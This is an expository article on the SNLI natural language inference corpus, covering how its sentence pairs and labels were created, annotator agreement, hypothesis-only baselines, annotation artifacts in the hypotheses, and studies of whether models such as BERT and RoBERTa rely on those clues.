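# Dataset difficulty and benchmark quality in natural language inference: the case of SNLI

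## How SNLI was built and what its labels mean

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 pairs of short English sentences, each labeled with what the first sentence implies about the second. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as about a hundred times larger than any other resource of its type, and big enough to train neural networks on. It became a standard test of whether a machine understands language.

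The first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Three possible hypotheses illustrate the three labels:

| Hypothesis | Given the premise, it is | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | definitely true | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | possibly true | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | definitely false | contradiction |

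Choosing the right label for a pair is the task of natural language inference, which older work calls recognising textual entailment.

The value of a high score on such a test depends on what makes its sentence pairs hard. Some pairs require reasoning or world knowledge. Others are hard only because the label is wrong or because two careful readers can defend different answers. Many pairs are easy for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Much of this results from how Bowman and colleagues collected the sentences.

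### Why inference

Testing understanding through inference predates SNLI. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) published a suite of inference problems for evaluating language systems and semantic theories, sorted by grammatical phenomenon, such as quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis and comparatives. Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003) set out the argument behind such tests in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*. Someone who can't tell that "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" contradicts "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" has not understood the two sentences, so detecting entailment and contradiction is a necessary criterion of understanding. Condoravdi and colleagues did not think it was sufficient, since understanding a text also means knowing what the world would have to be like for the text to be true.

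Condoravdi and colleagues also warned that clear skin is a poor measure of a measles cure if bleaching can remove the spots. They thought inference was part of understanding itself rather than just a symptom of it, and for people that seems right. But whether a model can get SNLI's labels without understanding the sentences depends on the data.

Bowman's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, compared inference with translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. A translation system also has to generate text, so it may translate badly even if it understands the source. Sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into favourable and unfavourable, covers one narrow aspect of meaning. Question answering also requires searching large sources and phrasing the answer. Inference requires only a representation of the two sentences and a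 simple decision about them. Bowman concluded that a model that succeeds at inference has shown that it can represent sentence meaning effectively. This claim is stronger than the one from 2003, and it holds only if a model cannot succeed in any other way.

Neural networks start out with almost no built-in knowledge of language, so they needed far more data than earlier datasets provided. *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, a set of slides on the project by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, lists the 1996 suite at about 300 problems, the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges at 7,000 pairs, and SICK, a corpus from 2014, at 10,000.

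### Writing the pairs

The premises already existed. Flickr30k is a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs from the sharing site Flickr. Crowd workers had written the captions, not the photographers, so they tend to describe literally what is in the picture, where a photographer might have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". (About 4,000 pairs, all in the training data, take their premises from a pilot study with a different caption collection, Visual Genome.)

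Bowman and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and used it, along with general knowledge, to write three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The example of the two dogs and the couch comes from the instructions, which explain that the last caption is definitely false because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. About 2,500 workers contributed, at an average of about $0.16 per task by Bowman's account. Since every task produced one hypothesis per label, the three labels are almost equally common, and random guessing is right about a third of the time.

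This was fast and cheap, and it let the workers write what they liked, but it also let them fall into habits. Bowman and colleagues kept a page of frequently asked questions for the workers, which warned against reusing one sentence for many captions. According to their slides, they revised the page about ten times to discourage overly regular data. The hypotheses were short, clustering at around seven words, while the average premise has 14. In his dissertation, Bowman looked for regularities that a model could exploit and found none of significance, though other researchers soon found annotation artifacts caused by the writing task.

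The workers had no manual. Bowman (2016), in the blog post *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, counts this as a strength because the labels then reflect what untrained people intuitively take a sentence to mean. It also makes entailment in SNLI looser than entailment in logic. The earlier RTE challenges used a similarly loose definition, repeated in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this kind of approach as "entailment by democracy", reasonable for someone who wants to study how entailment works in everyday language. SNLI's instructions are worded more strictly ("definitely"), but each worker decided what was definite enough. Later datasets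 have followed SNLI. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns inference data in Hebrew, adopts the convention that a plausible but unstated detail is neutral, and traces it to SNLI's photo-caption procedure rather than to a written rule.

Many SNLI labels depend on world knowledge. When Bowman checked 100 random test pairs by hand, 47 needed common sense beyond the meanings of words, such as the knowledge that people make snow angels by playing in snow. In one example from the dissertation, the premise describes two children in tan coats embracing, and the hypothesis is that two kids are running down a highway. The label is contradiction, but a reader can reach it only by supplying several unstated facts: people who embrace face each other, runners move in the direction they face, and two people in an embrace can't move in two directions. If the children were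 holding hands instead of embracing, the pair might be neutral.

### One photo, one event

The photographs were also meant to settle coreference, the question of whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Suppose the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis is that one sank in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking. If there may have been two boats, both sentences can be true and the pair is neutral.

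Anyone who wants a single correct label for every pair has to decide in advance whether the two sentences must describe the same event, and Bowman and colleagues point out that either choice causes problems. If the sentences may always describe different events, contradictions almost disappear, because only sweeping universal claims can still contradict each other. If they must describe the same event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", although nobody would ordinarily call these sentences contradictory. The problem had already come up in SICK, whose annotators reasonably declined to label a woman in an Egyptian headdress and a woman in an Indian headdress a contradiction, because there could be two women.

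SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, and makes this assumption natural by treating them as captions for one photo. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume that the photo is mainly of this dog and probably shows no other, and can contradict the caption by having that dog do something else. Labeling the sandwich sentence a contradiction also makes sense, because a photo of Ginsburg's appointment is not a photo of a man eating lunch, so the second caption is false of it. Bowman and colleagues thought this approach greatly reduced the problem but did not completely solve it.

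In SNLI, the contradiction label means that the hypothesis cannot describe the same photo as the premise. In one pair from the slides, a man is selling donuts at an exhibition in the premise, and a woman drinks coffee in a small cafe in the hypothesis. The pair is labeled a contradiction, even though both things could happen in the same city at the same time. Completely unrelated pairs are uncommon, though. Bowman found three in a sample of 100, all labeled contradiction.

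The dissertation also reprints the instructions for the people who later checked the labels, and these come close to a definition in terms of sets. Let *P* be all the photos that the premise could caption and *H* all the photos that the hypothesis could caption. Then:

- Entailment means that every photo in *P* is also in *H*.
- Contradiction means that no photo is in both.
- Neutral means that some photos in *P* are in *H* and some are not.

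The actual wording for neutral is looser than this. The second caption has to be one that could describe photos that fit the first caption but could also describe photos that don't. Read literally, that includes the instructions' own example of entailment. The premise there describes a spotted kitten playing with yarn, and the hypothesis, "A cat is playing", also fits photos of other cats playing. Annotators presumably followed the examples instead of the literal wording.

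### Checking the labels

Each label initially recorded only what one worker had meant to write. To check whether others read the pairs the same way, Bowman and colleagues sent 56,951 of them, about 10%, to a validation round. Four other annotators labelled each pair without seeing the writer's label, giving it five labels in total. After catching some random guessing early on, the researchers restricted validation to about 30 trusted workers.

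A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. For example, one pair has a premise in which a smiling woman in costume holds an umbrella and a hypothesis in which she is happy and the costume is a fairy's. The votes were neutral, neutral, entailment, contradiction and neutral, so the gold label is neutral. The slides divide the outcomes as follows:

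| Outcome of the vote | Share of validated pairs |
|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% |
| Three or four agree, the writer among them | 32.9% |
| Three or four agree against the writer | 6.8% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% |

Pairs without a majority label stay in the published files, but researchers leave them out of training and testing. Across the validated pairs, an individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own label helped decide the gold label.

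Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck, for which Fleiss' kappa corrects. If *P* is now the observed rate at which two annotators of the same pair agree, and *P*ₑ the rate to expect if they picked labels at random in the same overall proportions, then

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70. With three equally common labels, the chance agreement *P*ₑ is one third, so a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators agree on about 80% of pairs.

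Kappa is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Assuming again that each label's share is a third, if one annotator chooses contradiction, another will choose it too about 85% of the time, compared with 81% for entailment and 73% for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) links the lower agreement on neutral to the label being a catch-all for logically different cases, such as hypotheses that add detail and inferences that fail for pragmatic reasons. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some reflects real differences in reading, but kappa does not separate the two.

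The validation covered all 20,000 pairs in the two parts of the corpus that researchers use for evaluation, but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs. Roughly 93% of the training labels were therefore never checked. If the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, a vote would have failed to confirm the writer's label in 8.8% of them, or about 45,000 pairs.

### Training, scores and bits

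A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, which for SNLI are the three labels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier (its parameters) until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. Researchers then run the classifier on a test set of 10,000 pairs not used in training and report its accuracy, the percentage of pairs for which its label matches the gold label. They use another 10,000 pairs, the development set, to make decisions such as when to stop training. No Flickr caption appears in more than one of the three sets.

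Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on other data and training it further on the task at hand. Bowman and colleagues tried an early form of it on SICK, which has 4,500 training pairs. A network trained only on SICK reached 71.3% on SICK's test set, and one trained on SNLI and then on SICK reached 80.8%. A network trained only on SNLI reached 46.7%, and it labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs contradiction than neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the labelling task. The one-photo rule would produce this error, given how SICK's annotators labelled the headdress example.

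Most classifiers output a probability for each label, say 0.90 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, and predict the most probable label. Unlike accuracy, surprise takes the classifier's confidence into account. The surprise of an outcome with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0 bits, an outcome with an even chance has 1 bit, and an outcome with a one in four chance has 2 bits. In the example above, the surprise is 0.15 bits if the gold label is entailment and 5.6 bits if it is contradiction.

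Entropy is the average surprise to expect, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 0.54 bits for the three probabilities above. It is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for three equally likely labels, which is the highest value that three labels allow. The uncertainty about an SNLI label before reading either sentence is almost that high.

### The first scores, and a successor

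In 2015, two very different models scored almost the same. One, a classifier that Bowman and colleagues built on word features, used the difference in length between the sentences, several measures of word overlap, every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, and pairs of premise and hypothesis words with the same part of speech. It got 78.2% of the test set right. Its accuracy fell to 71.6% without the pairings of two-word sequences, and to 50.4% without any feature that refers to particular words.

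The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It summarised the premise and hypothesis separately, and further layers compared the two summaries. Its accuracy was 77.6%. A simpler network that only added up the numbers for the individual words, ignoring their order, still reached 75.3%, so most of what these models could extract from SNLI was available from the words alone. Some of it was specific to photographs. With only 100 training pairs, the feature classifier had already linked "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis, because most of the scenes are outdoors.

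The errors suggest the same thing. For a premise in which a racing driver leaps from a burning car, both models labelled the hypothesis "A race car driver escaping danger" neutral, but the gold label is entailment. Every model that Bowman and colleagues tested also labelled "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man.

Captions describe a single visible scene, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI to fill this gap and published the final version in 2018. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and the report of the 9/11 commission. The writing task was the same as SNLI's, except that the prompts were adapted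 to each genre. The training set covers only five genres, so there is a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. Verbs of belief such as "know" and "think" occur in 19% of MultiNLI's development pairs, and modal verbs such as "should" in 28%; in SNLI, each occurs in under 1%. Annotators agreed about as well as they had on SNLI, with 58.2% of validated pairs unanimous. But ESIM, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.7% when trained and tested on SNLI and only about 72% on either MultiNLI test set when trained on MultiNLI. A dataset can therefore be much harder for a model even when people agree on its labels about as often.

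## Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

An SNLI label describes the relation between two sentences, so a hypothesis without its premise should have no label to predict. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction only because the premise has two dogs running through a field. The premise alone doesn't help predict the label, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. If the hypothesis alone didn't help either, a classifier given only one of the two sentences would be right about a third of the time.

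In 2018 several groups independently found that a classifier given only the hypotheses is about twice as accurate as one that always gives the most common label, which is called the majority baseline. To build this hypothesis-only model, researchers delete the premise from every pair in the training and test sets, then train a classifier from scratch on the training hypotheses and their labels. They measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.

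Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, predicted labels from the hypotheses alone using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where the baselines are about 35%. The best classifier in the original SNLI paper, which used both premise and hypothesis, scored 78.2% on SNLI, so fastText achieved about three quarters of that classifier's margin over the baseline.

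More powerful networks have not raised the figure much. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) reports 69.0% for a neural network that reads the words of the hypothesis in order. BERT, a network that Google had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, reached 70.1% after fine-tuning on the hypotheses in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, reached 70% in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022). Since fastText ignores almost all word order and comes within a few points of these networks, most of the clues must be in the choice of words and short phrases.

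### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets, which they grouped by how the pairs were made. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. In judged datasets, people labeled pairs that somebody or something else had put together. Recast datasets were converted automatically from data for other tasks.

| Dataset | Construction | Pairs | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline |
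|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
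| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two elicited datasets show by far the largest gains over the baseline, which suggests that the clues come mainly from writing hypotheses to order. Poliak and colleagues were more cautious, because the results within the other two groups are mixed. Dataset size is also a confound, since the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, and a classifier may have had too few examples to learn whatever clues they contain.

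MPE is still a useful comparison because its sentences describe the same Flickr30k photographs as SNLI's. Its hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, and nobody wrote them with a label in mind. Few words in MPE are strongly associated with one label.

A model can sometimes label a hypothesis correctly without the premise even when the writing is not flawed. SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues thought that judging them this way might count as language understanding, though not as inference from a premise. In FN+, by contrast, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentences ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labeled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that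 it correctly labeled as entailed.

### The writers' habits

To find the clues in SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word *w* and each label *c*:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / ( *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. If half of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, instead of the expected third, the ratio is 1.5 and the PMI is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. A word that occurs only four times, always in contradictions, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.58 bits, although four cases are weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word's counts of 4, 0 and 0 become 104, 100 and 100, and it drops out of the ranking.

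The top-ranked words make it fairly easy to guess how the workers wrote their captions. A quick way to write a true caption is to name a broader category, so *animal* replaces "dog", *instrument* replaces "guitar" and *outdoors* replaces "beach". Another is to replace an exact number with "at least" or "some". A caption that might be true needs a plausible detail that the premise leaves out. Workers often added an adjective or superlative (*tall*, *sad*, *favorite*, *first*) or a reason for the action, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family.

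To write contradictions, many workers used *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. Others wrote that the person was asleep. Poliak and colleagues found that three of the ten words most indicative of contradiction were forms of "sleep", which they attributed to Flickr captions mostly describing people doing things that a sleeping person can't do. *Naked* contradicts any description of clothing, and *cat* contradicts the many captions about dogs.

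Phrases can predict the label even better than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training set for words and short word patterns, some with gaps, that mostly occur under one label. Some of the strongest are below, each with the share of hypotheses containing it that have that label.

| Label | Single words | Longer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (79%), instrument (74%), animal (69%) | "in this picture" (96%) |
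| Neutral | vacation (91%), winning (90%), favorite (89%) | "tall human" (99.7%) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), cats (93%), naked (89%) | "dog … sleeping" (98%) |

Workers used "tall human" to add a detail that the caption doesn't mention without committing to anything else about the person. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) found the same phrase in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, and also noticed that fewer phrases point to entailment than to the other labels. A worker can write an entailed caption just by leaving things out, which requires no new words.

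Leaving things out makes sentences shorter, so length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the hypotheses with at least twelve are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

No single clue helps much. The five words with the highest PMI for contradiction each occur in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions. FastText reaches 67% accuracy by combining many signals that are weak and rare, which may be why Bowman missed them when he looked for exploitable regularities.

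Gururangan and colleagues attribute some of these habits to the two-dogs example in the instructions, which every worker could imitate. In that example, the entailed caption says "animals outdoors" and drops the number, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch.

### A test for every word

Clue lists like these depend on arbitrary cutoffs for how rare a word may be. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced the cutoffs with a statistical test. They derived it from the strong claim that no single word should carry information about the label in any task that really tests language understanding. They call such tasks competency problems. For example, "amazing" can occur in a scathing film review, after a negation or as sarcasm, so someone who understands English doesn't judge the review by that word alone. In a three-label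 competency problem, each label would accompany every word exactly a third of the time, and any departure from this would be an artifact.

Suppose a word occurs *n* times, and a share *p̂* of these occurrences have a given label. With *p*₀ as the expected share, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* ).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a word occurs in 900 hypotheses and 450 of them are contradictions, the observed share is 1/2, the expected share is 1/3, and the typical chance deviation is √((1/3 × 2/3)/900), or 0.0157. Then *z* = 0.1667/0.0157, or about 10.6, which means the word's lean toward contradiction is more than ten times the typical chance deviation.

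Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so some would seem associated with a label by chance. They corrected for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the required *z* to roughly 5. The word that occurs four times, always in contradictions, has a *z* of only 2.8 and fails the test despite its high PMI. A word that occurs 90,000 times would pass if just over 34% of its occurrences had the same label.

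The test therefore flags very common words that lean slightly toward one label, which a PMI ranking misses. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. The purpose clauses probably explain "to", and "there" may be related to the sentence "There are animals outdoors" in the instructions.

More data from the same source would not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simplified model of a biased writer and two labels, 0 and 1. The writer draws examples from an unbiased pool, but whenever one combines a certain word with label 0, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples with that word, the share with label 1 is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is 1/2 if the writer has no bias, 2/3 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if *r* is 1. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset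 has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect. More writers would help if each had different quirks, because these would tend to cancel out, but habits that all of them picked up from the same instructions would remain.

### When a correlation does harm

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this standard treats different kinds of correlation alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive ratings in a set of restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. The rating depends on the adjective, whereas "pizza" correlates with it only because these reviewers like pizza. A classifier that has learned the correlation with "pizza" will fail on reviews by people who don't.

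Eisenstein also shows that words can carry information about the label even when the writers are unbiased. "Delicious" is uninformative about the rating only if reviewers write "wasn't delicious" exactly as often as "was delicious". Real language is almost never so evenly balanced, so nearly every word will fail Gardner and colleagues' standard in a large enough sample. Eisenstein argues that the correlations to worry about are between the label and words that could be changed without changing the label. Statistics alone can't identify these words, because doing so requires knowledge of the task.

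SNLI's clues don't fit clearly on either side of this distinction. If the premise has a dog running and the hypothesis has it sleeping, changing "sleeping" to "running" turns a contradiction into an entailment. The label depends on the word, as it does with "amazing". But the meaning of "sleeping" doesn't by itself make the word false of a photograph. Its strong link with contradiction comes from what the workers found convenient, much like the reviewers' taste for pizza. Eisenstein acknowledges a version of this problem for negation, which neither his criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' can single out. According to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), features that affect the label are the more common kind in language tasks.

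The clues help a classifier on SNLI but harm it on other text. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural settings.

The problem lies in the sample as a whole, which contains too many contradictions of one kind and too few of others. It doesn't make any individual pair wrong. Gururangan and colleagues stress that a dog is indeed an animal, and a model has to learn that. SNLI's validators could not have found the problem because they checked pairs one at a time.

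### The Hard and Easy subsets

Gururangan and colleagues used their fastText model to split the test set into an Easy subset, which it classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard subset containing the rest. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the full training set, including premises, and scored them on each subset.

| Model | Full test set | Hard | Easy |
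|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |

The full score is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. If *e* is the Easy share, then for DIIN

86.5 = 93.4*e* + 72.7(1 − *e*),

which gives *e* = (86.5 − 72.7)/(93.4 − 72.7) = 13.8/20.7, or two thirds. It has to come out this way, because the Easy share is just fastText's accuracy of 67.0% under another name. The weighting matters for reading headline scores, though. Two thirds of SNLI's test set consists of examples on which a model can do well without comparing the sentences, and DIIN's 86.5% looks a good deal better than its 72.7% on the rest.

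If clues settled the label in about half of the examples and fastText guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy would be about 67%, because random guessing is right a third of the time. The 67% accuracy therefore doesn't imply that two thirds of the examples contain a usable clue.

The Hard subset is also a skewed sample. It excludes every example whose clues pointed to the correct label, so the clues that remain tend to mislead. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a bare-chested man squeezes into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman with "no chest hair" who wrangles "his way" through it. "No chest hair" contains a clue for contradiction and "his way" is a clue for neutral, but the gold label is entailment.

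Some of the labels in the Hard subset are also doubtful. In 6.8% of validated pairs, the majority vote differed from the label the writer intended. The wording of such a hypothesis presumably still points to the writer's label, so a hypothesis-only model will tend to get the gold label wrong. If all these pairs were in the Hard subset, they would make up about a fifth of it.

Models have improved a great deal on the Hard subset since 2018. Liu and colleagues tested several on the same division of the test set:

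| Model | Full test set | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.6% | 75.2% |
| BERT (base) | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| XLNet (base) | 90.9% | 80.7% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 91.7% | 82.7% |

ESIM is the only one of these four models that was not pretrained on other text. RoBERTa makes a third fewer errors than ESIM on the full test set and 30% fewer on the Hard subset. If pretrained models were only better at exploiting clues in the hypothesis, they should not have improved so much on examples where the clues fastText uses fail.

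Larger models descended from BERT score little higher than BERT on the Hard subset. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reports 83.6% for both RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge. RoBERTa-large reached 85.1% after the training data was changed to weaken the clues to the label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) instead changed the training procedure so that a model learns less from examples a hypothesis-only model can already solve. This raised BERT's score by 1.6 or 2.5 points, depending on the variant.

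### Whether models rely on the clues

Gururangan and colleagues took the gap between the two subsets as evidence that inference models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as doubtful labels, so establishing that models rely on these clues requires experiments on the models themselves.

Tan and colleagues tested trained models on hypotheses paired with premises from other examples. Under SNLI's one-photo rule, two unrelated captions should nearly always count as a contradiction, and answering "contradiction" every time would match the original label about a third of the time. ESIM's accuracy against the original labels fell from 88% to 40.5%, fairly close to a third. A simpler network, which summarizes each sentence separately before comparing them, fell only from 70% to 50%, so it must have relied much more on the hypothesis.

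Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the high-*z* words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The words alone push the model toward a label, but Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

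Srikanth and Rudinger tested models in a way closer to normal use. They chose SNLI test pairs whose label a model could guess from the hypothesis alone, or from an unordered list of the words in both sentences. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis describes her riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relies only on the hypothesis will still predict contradiction.

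They made 300 such pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. RoBERTa, which scored 91% on the ordinary test set, had the following accuracy on the edited pairs:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so the model was clearly using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a reason to suspect that models ignore the premise, but not proof that they do. This seems right, but RoBERTa recognized the entailment only 42% of the time when the edited premise confirmed the extra detail in a formerly neutral hypothesis. Wording typical of neutral hypotheses may have swayed its predictions, though 50 examples are too few to be sure. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial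 Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on the full input still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

### When the guess fails

Feng and colleagues used two artificial datasets to show that an example, or an entire dataset, isn't necessarily difficult just because a hypothesis-only model fails on it. Researchers have concluded from such failures that the data is difficult.

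The first dataset contains three copies of every SNLI pair, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. Because every hypothesis occurs once with each label, a model that sees only the hypothesis can't exceed one-third accuracy. A model that also sees the premise can read the label directly from it.

A model trained on premises alone would expose that trick, so the second dataset hides the label in both sentences. Feng and colleagues put one of three code words (A, C or E) in the premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

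| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels once. One code word alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, but a model given both can predict it correctly every time without understanding any English.

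Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in the real SNLI, which has no planted code words. When they gave the hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which cut its error rate by 15%. With the full premise, BERT reached 88.3%.

In one test pair, the premise is that a boy hangs on a pole and smiles at the camera, and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. From the hypothesis alone, the model predicted entailment. With the word "camera" added from the premise, it predicted contradiction, apparently because several training pairs have a premise about a child smiling at a camera and a hypothesis about a child crying.

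Feng and colleagues count the whole gain as an artifact because they regard the extra noun as useless to a person. That may be too strict, since some of the 4.5 points could come from partial but legitimate evidence. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person who knew only that much might reasonably lean toward entailment. Even so, a model can get some examples in the Hard subset right from a fragment of the premise, so an example that a model gets wrong without the premise doesn't necessarily require inference.

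### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, used large language models instead of crowd workers to write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They gave several models SNLI's original instructions and kept the output of OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. To check the labels, they read 300 pairs from each source themselves. They also fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone.

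| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels that the checkers agreed with | Hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were slightly more reliable than the crowd workers', yet they can almost always be guessed from the hypothesis alone, so a dataset with good labels can still contain clues. The main reason seems to be repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Proebsting and Poliak trained simple classifiers that could see only the ten most informative words. These exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI, where the clues are spread over many more words.

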